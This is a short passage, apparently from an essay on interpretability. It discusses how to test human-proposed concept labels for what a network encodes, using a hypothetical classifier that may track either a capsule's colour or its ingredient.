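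The definition depends on human concepts in that we can use it only to test the ones we propose, not to list everything a network encodes. When two proposed labels both fit the data, we can at least construct cases where they differ. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes a hypothetical learner who has only seen treatments in which a capsule's colour and its ingredient went together. A classifier that fits those cases could be tracking either one. Its prediction for a capsule with the old colour and a new ingredient will show which.
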